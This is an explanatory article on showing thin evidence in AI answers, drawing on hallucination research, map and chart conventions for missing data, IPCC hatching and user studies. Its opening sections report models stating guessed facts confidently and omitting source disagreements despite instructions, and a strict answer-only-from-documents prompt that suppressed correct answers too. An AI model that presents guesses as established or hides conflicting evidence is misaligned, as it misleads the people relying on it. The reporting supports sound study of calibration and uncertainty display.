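# Representing the absence of knowledge in AI-generated answers

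## What does it mean for an AI answer to have thin support?

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions and writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The evidence behind their answers is of very uneven quality. One sentence may rest on thousands of documents and the next on a single forum post or nothing at all. The support for a claim is the evidence for it in the text developers used to train the model, in documents the system retrieved for the question, or in documents the user supplied. Support is thin when it is too scarce, poor or conflicting to justify the confidence with which the answer states the claim.

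Readers usually cannot see where an AI answer has thin support, because the wording is equally fluent throughout. Mapmakers face a related problem, because surveys rarely cover everything and a map has to distinguish places where surveyors found nothing from places where nobody looked. Researchers have tested ways of showing that difference on maps and, more recently, ways of showing doubt in AI answers.

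### How a model writes a sentence

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "uncertainty" may split into "un", "certain" and "ty". The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

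Suppose a model has written "The bridge opened in" and, for simplicity, that a year is one token. For a famous bridge, the model may put 97 percent of the probability on a single year. For an obscure one, it may spread the probability over sixty years, with none above 5 percent. The model gives a year in both cases, because that is what follows those words in ordinary text, and the reader sees a finished sentence without the probabilities.

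The model acquires these probabilities in pretraining, when an algorithm adjusts it to predict the next token across a huge body of text. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Large models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows regular patterns, but they can't work out a pet's birthday from other birthdays, however many they have seen. In the research paper behind the post, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

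The paper also puts a number on such errors. Its theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts. Let *sr* be the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the data. Then, with a probability of at least 99 percent, the error rate of a model fresh from pretraining is at least

*sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *E* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), *N* the number of training examples and *δ* a measure of the model's miscalibration. If *sr* is 20 percent and *N* is a billion, the two middle terms take off about half a percentage point each, which leaves roughly 19 percent minus *δ*. This holds even if every training text is true. The idea goes back to an estimator of Alan Turing's: the share of facts seen exactly once indicates how much the sample missed altogether, and there the model has nothing to go on.

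Calibration, the quantity behind *δ*, is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are correct. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she gave a 70 percent chance. The probabilities inside a model can be checked the same way, and models are often well calibrated right after pretraining. A well-calibrated model can still write falsehoods, since it may rightly give each of 365 dates a tiny probability while the text shows only the date the program picked. Kalai and colleagues add that later training can disturb calibration, and that most tests of models reward guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer.

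Many chatbots now search for documents and give them to the model with the question, but the model can still produce an answer that the documents do not contain. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that when the retrieved text was insufficient, all the models it tested often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Instructions can change this. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model instructed to answer only from its documents declined in all 147 runs when given three true but irrelevant passages. Without any documents, it had answered 83.7 percent of the questions correctly, so the strict instruction suppressed correct answers as well as unsupported ones.

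### Kinds of not knowing

"The model doesn't know" covers several situations that call for different responses. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how many beehives the local rules allow in a garden and get the answer, "You may keep up to three hives." The situation in any row of this table could have produced that answer.

| Situation | In the beehive case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never recorded | The council agreed a limit at a meeting, but nobody wrote it down | Asking the council |
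| Recorded, but the model did not learn it | One web page in the training data gives the limit, and the model cannot reproduce it | Looking up the page |
| Sources conflict | The council's site gives two hives, a beekeepers' guide four | Seeing both figures and where they come from |
| Newer than the training data | The council changed the limit last month | A current source |
| The question has no answer as it stands | The user did not name the town | A question back to the user |
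| True absence | The town's complete code of bylaws sets no limit | Nothing further: "no such law exists" is the answer |

In the first five rows the honest reply is some form of "I can't tell you yet". The last row permits a firm negative.

A data gap is a fact about the world that no dataset or document records. Such gaps can be larger than the data. *(Almost) All Data is Absent Data*, by Ross, Sengupta and Willett, gives the example of Calgary's public dataset on bicycle parking, which lists 211 indoor and 22 outdoor stalls in downtown car parks but omits many thousands of racks across the city. When a subject is documented but rare, models are more likely to invent facts about it. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, found that models treat these concepts much as they treat rare real ones.

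A model may fail to give a recorded fact because it never stored the fact or because it can't recall it. To separate the two, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact. If the model could supply the missing piece, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without extra reasoning before the answer, they failed to recall a quarter to a third. Rarity hurt recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 percent from the most-visited, but it directly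 recalled 63.3 percent of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6 percent from the most-visited.

The test for recall was strict, since a model had to succeed on all four versions of a question. Wikipedia also favours prominent facts, and less prominent ones, such as a town's beekeeping rules, may well not be stored at all. *LUMOS* (2026) used a different method and similarly found that, for material seen in training, models' internal states held information missing from their answers. It found that this gap narrows in larger models, but Calderon and colleagues found that recall failures persisted as models grew, so it is unclear whether increasing model size would solve the problem.

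When sources conflict, the model has evidence, but it points in different directions. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave small models pairs of documents that disagreed. Asked when the first Pokémon game came out, with one document giving 1996 and the other 1989, a model answered 1989, although the prompt had told it to describe any conflict first. Only 35.3 percent of 1,500 answers to prompts of this kind mentioned the disagreement. These models had about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, but larger models also leave out disagreements. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave larger models web pages on 100 contested questions. About half the claims in the answers stated something that some pages supported and others contradicted, without acknowledging the disagreement, and prompts that asked for balance barely helped. *ConflictScore*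 also cites an earlier finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for a quarter of open-domain questions, even when the question is clear.

Facts newer than the training data pose a different problem, because the outdated value may have excellent support. If a hundred pages repeat the old hive limit, the model can assign it a high probability, and nothing in the training data will show that the council has since voted to change it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of questions that a model should not answer directly, calls such cases "stale".

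Their collection also includes questions that more reading could not answer as written. In one, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Other questions depend on personal opinion, have no agreed answer, or rest on a false premise. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example of the last kind, which asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. A good reply would say that leopards have no wings, which is a true absence with good support.

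Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 models could tell a faulty question from one that has an answer beyond their reach. The distinction matters because a faulty question calls for clarification, while an answerable one calls for a search or a calculation. On questions that require outside facts, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 at recognising faulty questions but only 29 at recognising its own limits. Training models to reason at length often made the results worse. One large Qwen3 model scored 84.8 at recognising its limits in mathematics, while its reasoning version scored zero. Such a model may therefore be right to say "I don't know" but give the wrong reason.

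Concluding that a claim is false takes more evidence than its absence from a database. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) sets out two assumptions that database researchers use to interpret missing information. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from a database is false, while under the open-world assumption, its truth is unknown. Suppose a database lists Marie Curie as Polish and gives no other citizenship. The closed-world assumption correctly implies that she was not Australian, but it also wrongly implies that she was not French. Under the open-world assumption, both would be unknown.

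A database can justify answering "no" when the relevant part of it is complete, meaning that it holds every true entry. A full list of Nobel laureates in physics, for example, shows that Stephen Hawking never won that prize. Without completeness or contrary evidence, even absurd questions stay open. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of whether Bob Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu. A database with 500 of his songs can only return "maybe" unless it names another composer. Likewise, an AI that has searched for a law without finding it can say "I found no such law," but it can say "no such law exists" only if the source it searched was complete.

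### What an outline does for a map

A map of 40 districts shows all 40, even if no one collected figures for some of them. If three are blank, a reader can count them, and a legend can explain that blank means "no data". A paragraph on the same survey can cover only 37 districts and still read as complete, because nothing in the text marks where the other three would have been. A model may also supply a plausible figure for a missing district. Filling a data gap with an estimated value is called imputation, and statisticians normally mark the result as an estimate.

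Maps have this advantage only for gaps inside their frame. Ross and colleagues contrast gaps inside an existing dataset with a speck of data in an endless void. Calgary's table has no blank cells for the missing bicycle racks because nobody gave them a row. Most questions to a chatbot have no agreed frame, so designers have to create a place to show the gap, perhaps with a cautious phrase, a coloured word, a link or an empty space. A signal is any wording, mark or interface element meant to show the reader that support is thin.

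### Four tests for a signal

Whether a signal works depends on four questions:

1. Do readers notice it?
2. Do they understand it, for example by taking red shading to mean doubt and not importance?
3. Do they act on it, by checking the claim, changing their own answer or declining to use the AI's?
4. Do they judge better as a result?

The third question concerns reliance, which means accepting or acting on an AI answer. Overreliance means doing so when the answer is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude. People may distrust a system and still have to use it. Raees and Papangelis also warn against measuring success by how often people agree with an AI. Someone who accepts every answer from an accurate system will usually be right without evaluating any of them.

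The fourth question therefore needs its own measure, discrimination, which is the share of correct AI answers that readers accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. In the invented example below, readers see 100 answers, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 72 of 80 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 20 points | 78 |
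| Same warning on every answer | 56 of 80 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 points | 66 |
| Signal mainly on wrong answers | 68 of 80 (85%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 55 points | 82 |

With the general warning, readers accept 10 wrong answers instead of 14, which would look like a success in an experiment that measured only overreliance. But they also reject 16 more correct answers, and they are no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If 80 answers were wrong and 20 were correct, with the same acceptance rates, the warning would raise the number of right decisions from 42 to 54. General caution can therefore help when a system is mostly wrong, but discrimination would still be 20 points.

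Even when a system's stated confidence is well calibrated, discrimination can still be poor, because it depends on what readers do with that confidence. People tend to find it hard to tell when an AI is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its view 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. The AI systems in these datasets gave short verdicts, not written answers.

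A signal of uncertainty can change how often people accept AI answers without changing how well they tell correct answers from wrong ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with written AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw each word shaded according to the model's uncertainty. This group accepted more of the correct answers than people who saw no shading (88.6 percent against 82.7), but also more of the wrong ones (57.3 against 51.7). The gap between acceptance of correct and wrong answers was 31.3 points with shading and 31.0 without it.

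## How do maps show that nothing is known about a place?

In *Representing the Presence of Absence in Cartography* (2019), the cartographer Anthony Robinson writes that maps normally leave a place empty when its data are missing, though a few use a special colour instead. Leaving it empty makes the map ambiguous. On a map of pharmacies, a street with no symbol may have no pharmacy, or nobody may have surveyed it.

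### Missing data and data about absence

Robinson distinguishes missing data from data that describe an absence. His example of missing data is a map of Twitter messages during a disaster. Such a map draws attention to places where people are posting, but the worst-hit places may be those where the usual messages have stopped. To show where messages have stopped, a mapmaker has to know how many normally come from each place, since a quiet district may have few users.

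A city may have a record for every plot of land, including those with abandoned buildings, so complete data can still describe an absence. Robinson used property records to map blight in a Detroit neighbourhood. A house recorded as abandoned is a true absence, while one that no inspector visited is a data gap. If a map leaves both blank, the city can't tell which house needs a demolition crew and which needs an inspector.

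Many datasets record only what is there, so it is hard to tell whether a gap means that nothing is there or that nothing was recorded. *Seeing what is not shown* (Hengesbach, McInerny and Porto de Albuquerque, 2022) examines an online map that encourages people in Berlin to water the city's trees. Each tree in the city's data appears as a dot, coloured according to recent rainfall. Between the dots there may be no tree, or a tree that the city did not record. The researchers laid the dots over satellite images of one district and found what looked like trees without dots, but they could not tell whether each was an unrecorded public tree, a private tree, or another plant.

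They also found gaps inside the records. About 2,000 trees on their map lacked at least one of nine details such as age, height and species, and 18 lacked all nine. Trees close together sometimes lacked the same details, possibly because they stood in backyards that surveyors could not enter. The original map showed none of these gaps, and its clean design made the data look complete.

### Eight ways to mark a gap

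Robinson proposes techniques for still maps and for moving or interactive ones. The table below applies the eight techniques for still maps to an invented example. The map shades districts from pale to dark blue, with darker shades where asthma is more common, and one district sent in no figures. The last column gives misreadings that seem likely if the map has no legend. Robinson left it to later research to test such designs on readers.

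| Technique | How the district looks | What a reader might take it for |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | No fill, only the background | A rate of zero, or land outside the study area |
| Hue | A colour from outside the scale, such as grey or orange | An extra category or, if the colour is vivid, a danger zone |
| Saturation | A greyish, washed-out blue | A low rate |
| Value (lightness) | A much lighter or darker blue | A very low or very high rate |
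| Transparency | A see-through fill, with roads or terrain visible beneath | A low rate |
| Blur | Soft, smeared edges | A gradual or disputed boundary, or a printing fault |
| Texture | Stripes or dots | A type of land such as marsh, or two categories that overlap |
| Shadow | Shading that makes the district look raised or sunken | A hill or, on a screen, a district the user has selected |

Saturation, value and transparency suit a doubtful estimate better than a data gap. They modify a colour that stands for a figure, so a mapmaker who used them for a district with no data would first have to impute a figure.

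There is no consistent standard for showing missing data on maps, charts or diagrams, according to a review of 61 papers from many fields. Polat Kayali, Basiri and Solomon wrote the review, *Is There Consistency in Visualising Missing Data?*, for the EuroCarto conference in September 2026. Hue appeared in 43 of the papers, transparency in 15, blank space in 14, blur and texture in 8 each, saturation in 7, value in 6 and shadow in 1. Some papers used more than one technique. The reviewers called for tests with users, which they plan to run.

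The lead for hue is weaker evidence of a convention than it appears, because any colour counts as hue, whether a paper uses grey or red. The reviewers also searched for "uncertainty", which brought in papers about doubtful values as well as missing ones. The counts do not contradict Robinson's remark that a special colour is rare, since he was describing maps in general and the reviewers selected papers that deal with missing data.

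### Where the mark goes

After picking a technique, a mapmaker still has to decide how to fit it into the map. *How to Assess Visual Communication of Uncertainty?* (Kinkeldey, MacEachren and Schiewe, 2014) reviews 44 user studies from 1992 to 2014 and sorts the designs by three such choices. Most of these studies dealt with uncertain values, but the same choices arise with missing data.

Mapmakers can show data and their quality on a single map or on two maps side by side. Most direct comparisons found no significant difference between the two designs, though the task sometimes mattered. In an experiment by Viard and colleagues (2011), people compared places equally well with either design but ranked them less accurately with two maps. Gerharz and Pebesma (2009), by contrast, found that people read uncertainty values better from separate maps than from a single map that whitened the uncertain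 areas. A single map can become cluttered, while two maps make readers look back and forth. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Spatial Uncertainty Visualisation with a Layered Grammar of Graphics*, add that readers may overlook a separate uncertainty map. They also note that in two-variable colour schemes, which blend a colour for the value with one for its uncertainty, each colour can distort how people see the other.

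Kinkeldey and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Edwards and Nelson (2001) compared showing certainty on the map with showing it in the legend. Some readers saw circles whose size gave the value and whose shade or sharpness gave its certainty. Others got a written statement or a small reliability diagram in the legend. The circles worked much better than either.

Mapmakers also choose whether to change a symbol already on the map or add a new one. Fading a district's colour changes an existing symbol, while stripes, error bars and the reliability zones on sea charts are additions. In interviews by Slocum and colleagues (2003), people with a scientific background preferred added symbols and less experienced people preferred changes of colour and transparency. The interviewers thought this was because changed colours gave a better overview, while added symbols made detailed analysis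 easier.

Mapmakers must also choose between a static map and one that moves or responds to the user, for example by switching between the data and their quality at a click. Kinkeldey and colleagues found little evidence that moving or interactive maps work better. Aerts and colleagues (2003) found that people were more accurate with two static maps side by side than with a map they could switch, and Evans (1997) found no significant difference between static and flickering maps.

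People's preferences are an unreliable guide to these choices. Participants in a study by Drecki (2002) preferred colour saturation although they did poorly with it. The evidence is also uneven. Most of the studies recruited students, and the tasks differed so much that two tests of the same technique could easily produce conflicting results. Kinkeldey and colleagues describe their own generalisations as starting points.

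### Which symbols look uncertain

A mark needs less explanation if people already associate it with uncertainty. In *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, MacEachren, Roth and colleagues (2012) asked 72 students and professionals in geographic information science to rate how logical 76 sets of symbols were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each set had three symbols running from certain to uncertain. In 22 of the sets, only one visual property varied, such as size or colour. These sets covered eleven properties, each in both directions, so participants rated both "lighter means less certain" and "darker means less certain".

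| Mean rating | Visual property, in the direction people found logical |
|---|---|
| Above 5 | Fuzziness (fuzzier is less certain), location (further from the centre is less certain), value (lighter is less certain) |
| Between 4 and 5 | Arrangement (more disordered is less certain), size (smaller is less certain), transparency (more obscured is less certain) |
| Below 4 | Saturation, hue, orientation, shape |

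The low score for saturation was surprising, because earlier writers had often recommended faded colours as a natural sign of doubt. Hue also scored below 4, although Polat Kayali and colleagues found it more often than any other technique. Colours such as blue and orange have no natural order, so they show *degrees* of doubt poorly. They can still mark a data gap, which has no degrees and only needs to look different from everything on the scale.

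The other 54 sets represented particular kinds of uncertainty, and half of them used pictures, such as a smiley face or a traffic light. The pictures scored only slightly higher than the abstract symbols, with a mean of 5.13 against 4.98.

In a second experiment, 30 people with similar backgrounds used the symbols on simple maps. Each map showed two regions with nine symbols apiece, and participants had to click on the region whose information was less certain overall. In an easy case, one region had seven "uncertain" symbols and the other had one. Each person did this 240 times, with 20 sets of symbols in 12 combinations. People were equally accurate overall with pictures and abstract symbols, but they took longer with pictures, averaging 3.8 seconds compared with 3.1. Fuzziness and value did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed. Most of the symbols tested had been rated highly,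 so the experiment can't establish how many mistakes a poorly rated symbol would cause.

In both experiments, the researchers told people which end of the scale meant "uncertain", so the experiments measured how well a symbol fits a meaning that people already know. Without a legend, a reader may still take a blurred dot for something else. The experiments also provide little evidence about data gaps specifically. The researchers list nine types of uncertainty, including incompleteness, as when only 75 percent of places report, but for the experiments they combined it with six other types into a general category called trustworthiness.

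The choice of lighter or darker shades to mark uncertainty also affects what stands out. Lighter shades match people's idea of doubt, but they make uncertain places fade into the background. Leitner and Buttenfield (2000), whose work Kinkeldey and colleagues review, tested lightness, saturation and texture and got the most accurate answers when darker shades marked the uncertain places. A mapmaker who wants readers to notice a gap may therefore have to use darker shades, which feel less natural, and explain them in the legend.

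### Why climate maps use more than one mark

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes maps of how rainfall, temperature and wind may change. Each map divides the world into grid boxes and colours each box by the average change across dozens of climate models. Because an average can hide differences between the models, the maps also carry an overlay of lines. The IPCC's *Atlas*, a chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report (2021), sets out the rules for drawing the overlay.

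The more advanced version of the overlay depends on two checks. Iturbide (2021), a contributor to the *Atlas*, works through them for June-to-August rainfall in South America, using 33 models, in the public notebook *Calculation and hatching of the uncertainty in projected delta changes*.

The first check is whether the change exceeds natural variability. Average rainfall differs from one 20-year period to the next even without global warming. To measure this, climate scientists take a simulation of the pre-industrial climate and calculate the standard deviation of its 20-year averages, *σ*. A model passes if its projected change is larger than

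*γ* = √2 × 1.645 × *σ*

The factor √2 is needed because a change is the difference between two averages that both vary, and 1.645 corresponds to a confidence level of 90 percent. If *σ* is 2 percent of normal rainfall, for instance, the change has to exceed about 4.7 percent. At least 66 percent of the models, or 22 of 33, must pass.

The second check is whether at least 80 percent of all the models, or 27 of 33, show the same direction of change. A grid box that meets both conditions has a robust change, and the map shows its colour without lines. If too few models exceed the variability threshold, diagonal lines mark the box as "no change or no robust signal". If enough models exceed it but fewer than 80 percent of all the models show the same direction, crossed lines mark conflicting signals.

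The IPCC also has a simple version that uses only the check on direction and draws diagonal lines wherever fewer than 80 percent of models agree. Four invented grid boxes show how the two versions differ:

| Grid box | Average rainfall change | Models above the variability threshold | Models that project more rain | Simple overlay | Advanced overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +14% | 30 of 33 | 31 of 33 | None | None (robust change) |
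| B | +1% | 7 of 33 | 18 of 33 | Diagonal lines | Diagonal lines (no robust change) |
| C | +1% | 26 of 33 | 18 of 33 | Diagonal lines | Crossed lines (conflicting models) |
| D | +2% | 5 of 33 | 30 of 33 | None | Diagonal lines (no robust change) |

Boxes B and C have the same average, so they have the same colour, and the simple overlay gives them the same lines. A single mark for "uncertain" would hide the difference between them, though a water company would need to treat them very differently. In box B, most models project rainfall within its usual range. In box C, most project a large change but are split about evenly between more rain and less, so the company should prepare for both floods and shortages.

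On the maps of physical climate change in the IPCC's previous major report, hatching covered every area where the average change was small. The IPCC later acknowledged that this category mixed places where models consistently projected little change with places where they projected large changes in opposite directions. Some unmarked areas on those maps had no defined meaning. The newer rules assign every grid box to exactly one category and leave areas with robust results free of lines, which make the colours beneath harder to read.

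The newer categories still lose some information. The advanced version uses the same diagonal lines for box B, where some models project more rain and others less, and box D, where nearly all project slightly more. Its cut-offs are also partly a matter of judgement. The IPCC considered 90 percent agreement too strict for rainfall and avoided 66 percent because it would convey weak confidence. Every model counts equally, although some share components and are likely to make the same mistakes.

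Readers also have to learn what the lines mean, and the meaning has changed between reports. A 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming used cross-hatching to mark areas where the models agreed, but a special report on the ocean and ice a year later used hatching to mark areas where they disagreed. Someone who applied the first report's key to the second would have mistaken disagreement for agreement. Even within the Sixth Assessment Report, one chapter uses the simple overlay for rainfall and another uses the advanced one. National delegations asked for a clear legend inside each figure, and for captions that say "diagonal lines" instead of "hatching".

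The overall change in a region may be known even when lines on a map mark many of its grid boxes as having no robust change. On a map of the heaviest five-day rainfall expected in South Asia late this century, the IPCC found no robust change in many boxes, where local variability is large. Averaged over the whole region, however, the increase was robust.

None of these overlays marks a data gap, because a climate model produces a value for every grid box. Records of past weather do have gaps, and the IPCC marks these separately. Its summary of changes since the 1950s draws each inhabited region as a hexagon. Stripes mean low agreement about the type of change, and solid grey means that data or published studies are too limited. Grey therefore covers two different problems. A region without measurements needs weather stations, while a region without studies may only need someone to analyse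 existing measurements.

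## Do readers notice missing data?

When a chart or map leaves a data gap unmarked, readers have to notice it themselves. This is hard because people detect and learn from what is present more easily than from what is absent, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect.

People notice what is present more easily than what is absent. When players have to work out from examples which cards win a game, they discover "cards with a star win" more easily than "cards without a star win", although both rules are equally simple. People also find a single Q among many Os faster than a single O among many Qs, because the Q's tail stands out. *Making Absence Visible* (Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on this effect. Infants pay more attention to added features than to removed ones. Adults are slower to judge that something is absent than that it is present, and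 they are less sure of that judgement even when it is right.

People notice an absence only if they expected something to be there. If a summary of a drug omits its interactions with alcohol, a doctor may notice at once, but a patient who has never heard of such interactions will think the summary is complete. People often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well, so they may not notice what an answer leaves out.

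### Noticing a missing category

Ben Shoshan and colleagues tested whether a point of comparison helps. They recruited 100 adults online, nearly all from the United States and the United Kingdom, and showed each three bar charts, on energy sources, daily incomes and political regimes. Each chart included a place called E1, which the researchers had deliberately made extreme. In the energy chart, for example, E1 relied mostly on gas and lacked sources that other places used. Half the participants saw E1 next to the world average, and the other half saw it next to two or three real places, such as Costa Rica, Cuba and France.

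Participants first answered an open question about how E1 compared with the rest of the chart. They then saw the same charts again and wrote what they would expect to find in E1 that seemed "missing or notably minimal". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, coded each answer for whether it expressed any idea of absence. A linguist independently coded 120 of the 600 answers and agreed with the model on 92 percent of them.

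| Answers that mentioned an absence | Open question, world average | Open question, example places | Direct question, world average | Direct question, example places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 28% | 58% | 88% | 94% |
| Incomes | 28% | 42% | 84% | 90% |
| Regimes | 36% | 50% | 92% | 90% |
| All three | 30.7% | 50.0% | 88.0% | 91.3% |

The researchers had predicted that examples would work better than an average. They argue that an average gives readers a finished standard, whereas examples make readers work out for themselves what a typical place looks like, and that this effort makes an absence more noticeable. The experiment did not test that explanation directly, and a simpler one is possible. If three other countries all have a bar for hydropower, a missing fourth bar is conspicuous. One participant remarked that E1 was the only country without hydropower, a comparison that a chart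 with a single average would not have allowed.

The advantage of examples is also less certain than it appears from the totals. When each chart was tested separately, the advantage was statistically significant for energy but not for incomes or regimes. The combined test of all three charts treated the 150 answers in each group as independent, although 50 people had given three each.

The direct question had a much larger effect, and the two kinds of comparison no longer differed significantly when it was asked. Most people could evidently see an absence once they looked for one. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the question itself, because it always came second, after participants had already studied each chart. The question also implied that something was missing. Because this was true of every chart, the researchers could not check whether the question also leads people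 to report absences that aren't there. If it does, it may make readers more suspicious without making them better at telling a complete chart from an incomplete one.

The measure was also generous, since an answer counted if it expressed absence in any form. A remark that E1 had far less hydropower than the others scored the same as naming a category with no bar. However, people who didn't mention an absence may still have noticed it.

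E1's data were complete, so an empty space in the chart meant zero. The experiment therefore tested whether people notice a true absence, and they may be better or worse at noticing data gaps. When asked what was missing, one participant listed data labels, explanations of terms and the overall population. These are reasonable complaints about the data, but the model recorded no mention of absence. Another participant replied that nothing was missing because the totals seemed to add up to 100 percent. That is a sensible first check for data gaps, but shares can add up to 100 percent even if nobody measured one of the categories.

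### Zeros, gaps and explanations

When a value really is missing, the designer of a line graph has to decide what to draw in its place. Eaton, Plaisant and Drizd (2005) gave 30 people graphs in one of three versions, which *Visualization of missing data* (2024), a survey of the field, describes as follows:

- The "misleading" version drew every missing value as zero.
- The "absent" version left missing values out and broke the line.
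- The "coded" version also broke the line, and an icon at the next recorded point gave the reason for the gap.

People did not always notice the missing data in the misleading version. A zero for a month without records looks the same as a zero for a month in which nothing happened. If the software uses that zero to calculate the average for the year, the average is wrong too. Even people who realised that data were missing sometimes drew general conclusions from what remained. Participants preferred the coded version because it gave a reason for the missing data.

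Song and Szafir (2018) add in *Where's My Data?* that people in this experiment answered confidently even when crucial data were missing, and that the three versions did not differ significantly. But with 30 participants, the experiment could have detected only large differences.

Explaining a gap may also make people more willing to take risks. *Effects of Visualizing Missing Data* (Andreasson and Riveiro, 2014) compared an empty space, a fuzzy symbol, and an empty space with an explanation. With the explained gap, people were significantly more confident in their decisions than with the fuzzy symbol, and they made the most risky choices. A risky choice can be the right one, so this result alone does not show whether the explanation helped or harmed. Song and Szafir note that the participants strongly disliked the fuzzy symbol, although participants in a study by MacEachren and colleagues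 found fuzziness among the most logical symbols for uncertainty.

### A smooth guess can look better than a gap

Song and Szafir ran four online experiments with 303 people in total, two with line graphs and two with bar charts. Each graph showed the number of tweets per minute over an hour, which makes 60 values. The researchers generated the values by computer and deleted 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent of them at random. They then imputed the missing values in one of three ways:

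- zero-filling, which puts a zero in every gap
- the mean of the remaining values
- linear interpolation, which puts the estimate on a straight line between its neighbours, so that a gap between 40 and 50 tweets becomes 45

Each type of graph had seven displays. One left out the estimates, and the other six showed them but marked them as estimates, for example with colour, hollow points or error bars (vertical lines showing how far off a value may be). Each participant saw 84 graphs, one for every combination of display, imputation method and amount of missing data, plus three easy ones to check their attention.

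Participants in two of the experiments had to say which half-hour had more tweets on average, and those in the other two had to say which had the larger overall rate of change. After each graph, they rated their own confidence and the data's credibility, completeness and reliability from 1 to 7. The researchers combined completeness and reliability into a single quality score. The results below are for line graphs.

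| How the graph showed missing values | Quality (averages) | Correct answers (averages) | Quality (trends) | Correct answers (trends) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with error bar, line runs through it | 4.53 | 76.5% | 4.85 | 64.9% |
| Estimate and adjoining line in red | 4.30 | 77.0% | 4.76 | 61.6% |
| Estimate with error bar, line stops on either side | 3.85 | 76.0% | 4.06 | 63.6% |
| Gap | 3.60 | 74.0% | 4.19 | 62.6% |

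The two displays with error bars contain the same information and differ only in whether the line runs through the estimate. In the averaging task, running the line through the estimate raised the quality score from 3.85 to 4.53. A plain gap scored 3.60. Participants also found the data more credible with joined estimates than with gaps (4.59 against 4.08) and were more confident in their answers (4.63 against 4.29). But the choice of display made no significant difference to accuracy in either task.

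Part of the difference in ratings is reasonable, because a line with holes looks less complete and completeness is half of the quality score. But the same amount of data was missing in every display. A tutorial had told people that some values were missing, that the researchers had "guessed" them, and how each display marked the guesses. The experiment therefore tested how people judge estimates they know about, not whether they notice unmarked ones. They still rated the smoother graph more highly.

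In the averaging task, accuracy depended on how good the estimates of the missing values were. Participants picked the right half-hour 81.2 percent of the time with interpolation, 76.5 percent with the mean and 70.6 percent with zeros. These figures are based on counting the estimates as data, but the order is the same when they are excluded. In the trend task, the imputation method made no significant difference. That task was hard, with about 63 percent of answers correct when guessing would give 50 percent.

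Joining the estimates with a line improved the ratings even when the estimates were zeros. Participants rated the quality of joined zeros 4.09 in the averaging task, significantly higher than zeros in any other display and higher than gaps overall (3.60), but they picked the right half-hour only 69.4 percent of the time. Song and Szafir also observed that ratings for joined error bars held up well as the amount of missing data grew. They warn that such a display may keep data looking good as its actual quality falls, though they consider this observation preliminary.

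This result matters for AI answers because a model's guesses read as fluently as its well-supported claims. An answer that admits a gap reads less smoothly, and readers may think less of it even though it is the better answer. The problem could be worse in text, since the estimates in the graphs were marked and invented figures in text usually are not. Song and Szafir tested only graphs, so this remains a hypothesis about text.

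Their gaps were also fairly harmless, because deleting values at random usually leaves the overall shape of a graph intact, and people could often answer correctly from what was left. Real gaps tend to cluster, as on Robinson's map of messages during a disaster. A smooth line across such a gap could hide what a reader needs to know.

### When the display changes accuracy

Bar charts have an additional problem, because a missing bar looks the same as a bar of zero height. The introduction to *Where's My Data?* states that highlighting or annotating estimates leads to more accurate interpretation. In the four experiments, display affected accuracy only once, when people compared averages in bar charts:

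| How the bar chart showed missing values | Quality | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured bar | 4.71 | 83.2% |
| Bar with error bar | 4.82 | 81.5% |
| Bar with a fading end | 4.71 | 79.6% |
| Bar in a sketchy, hand-drawn style | 4.41 | 78.7% |
| No bar | 3.60 | 76.4% |
| Point with error bar | 4.26 | 75.7% |
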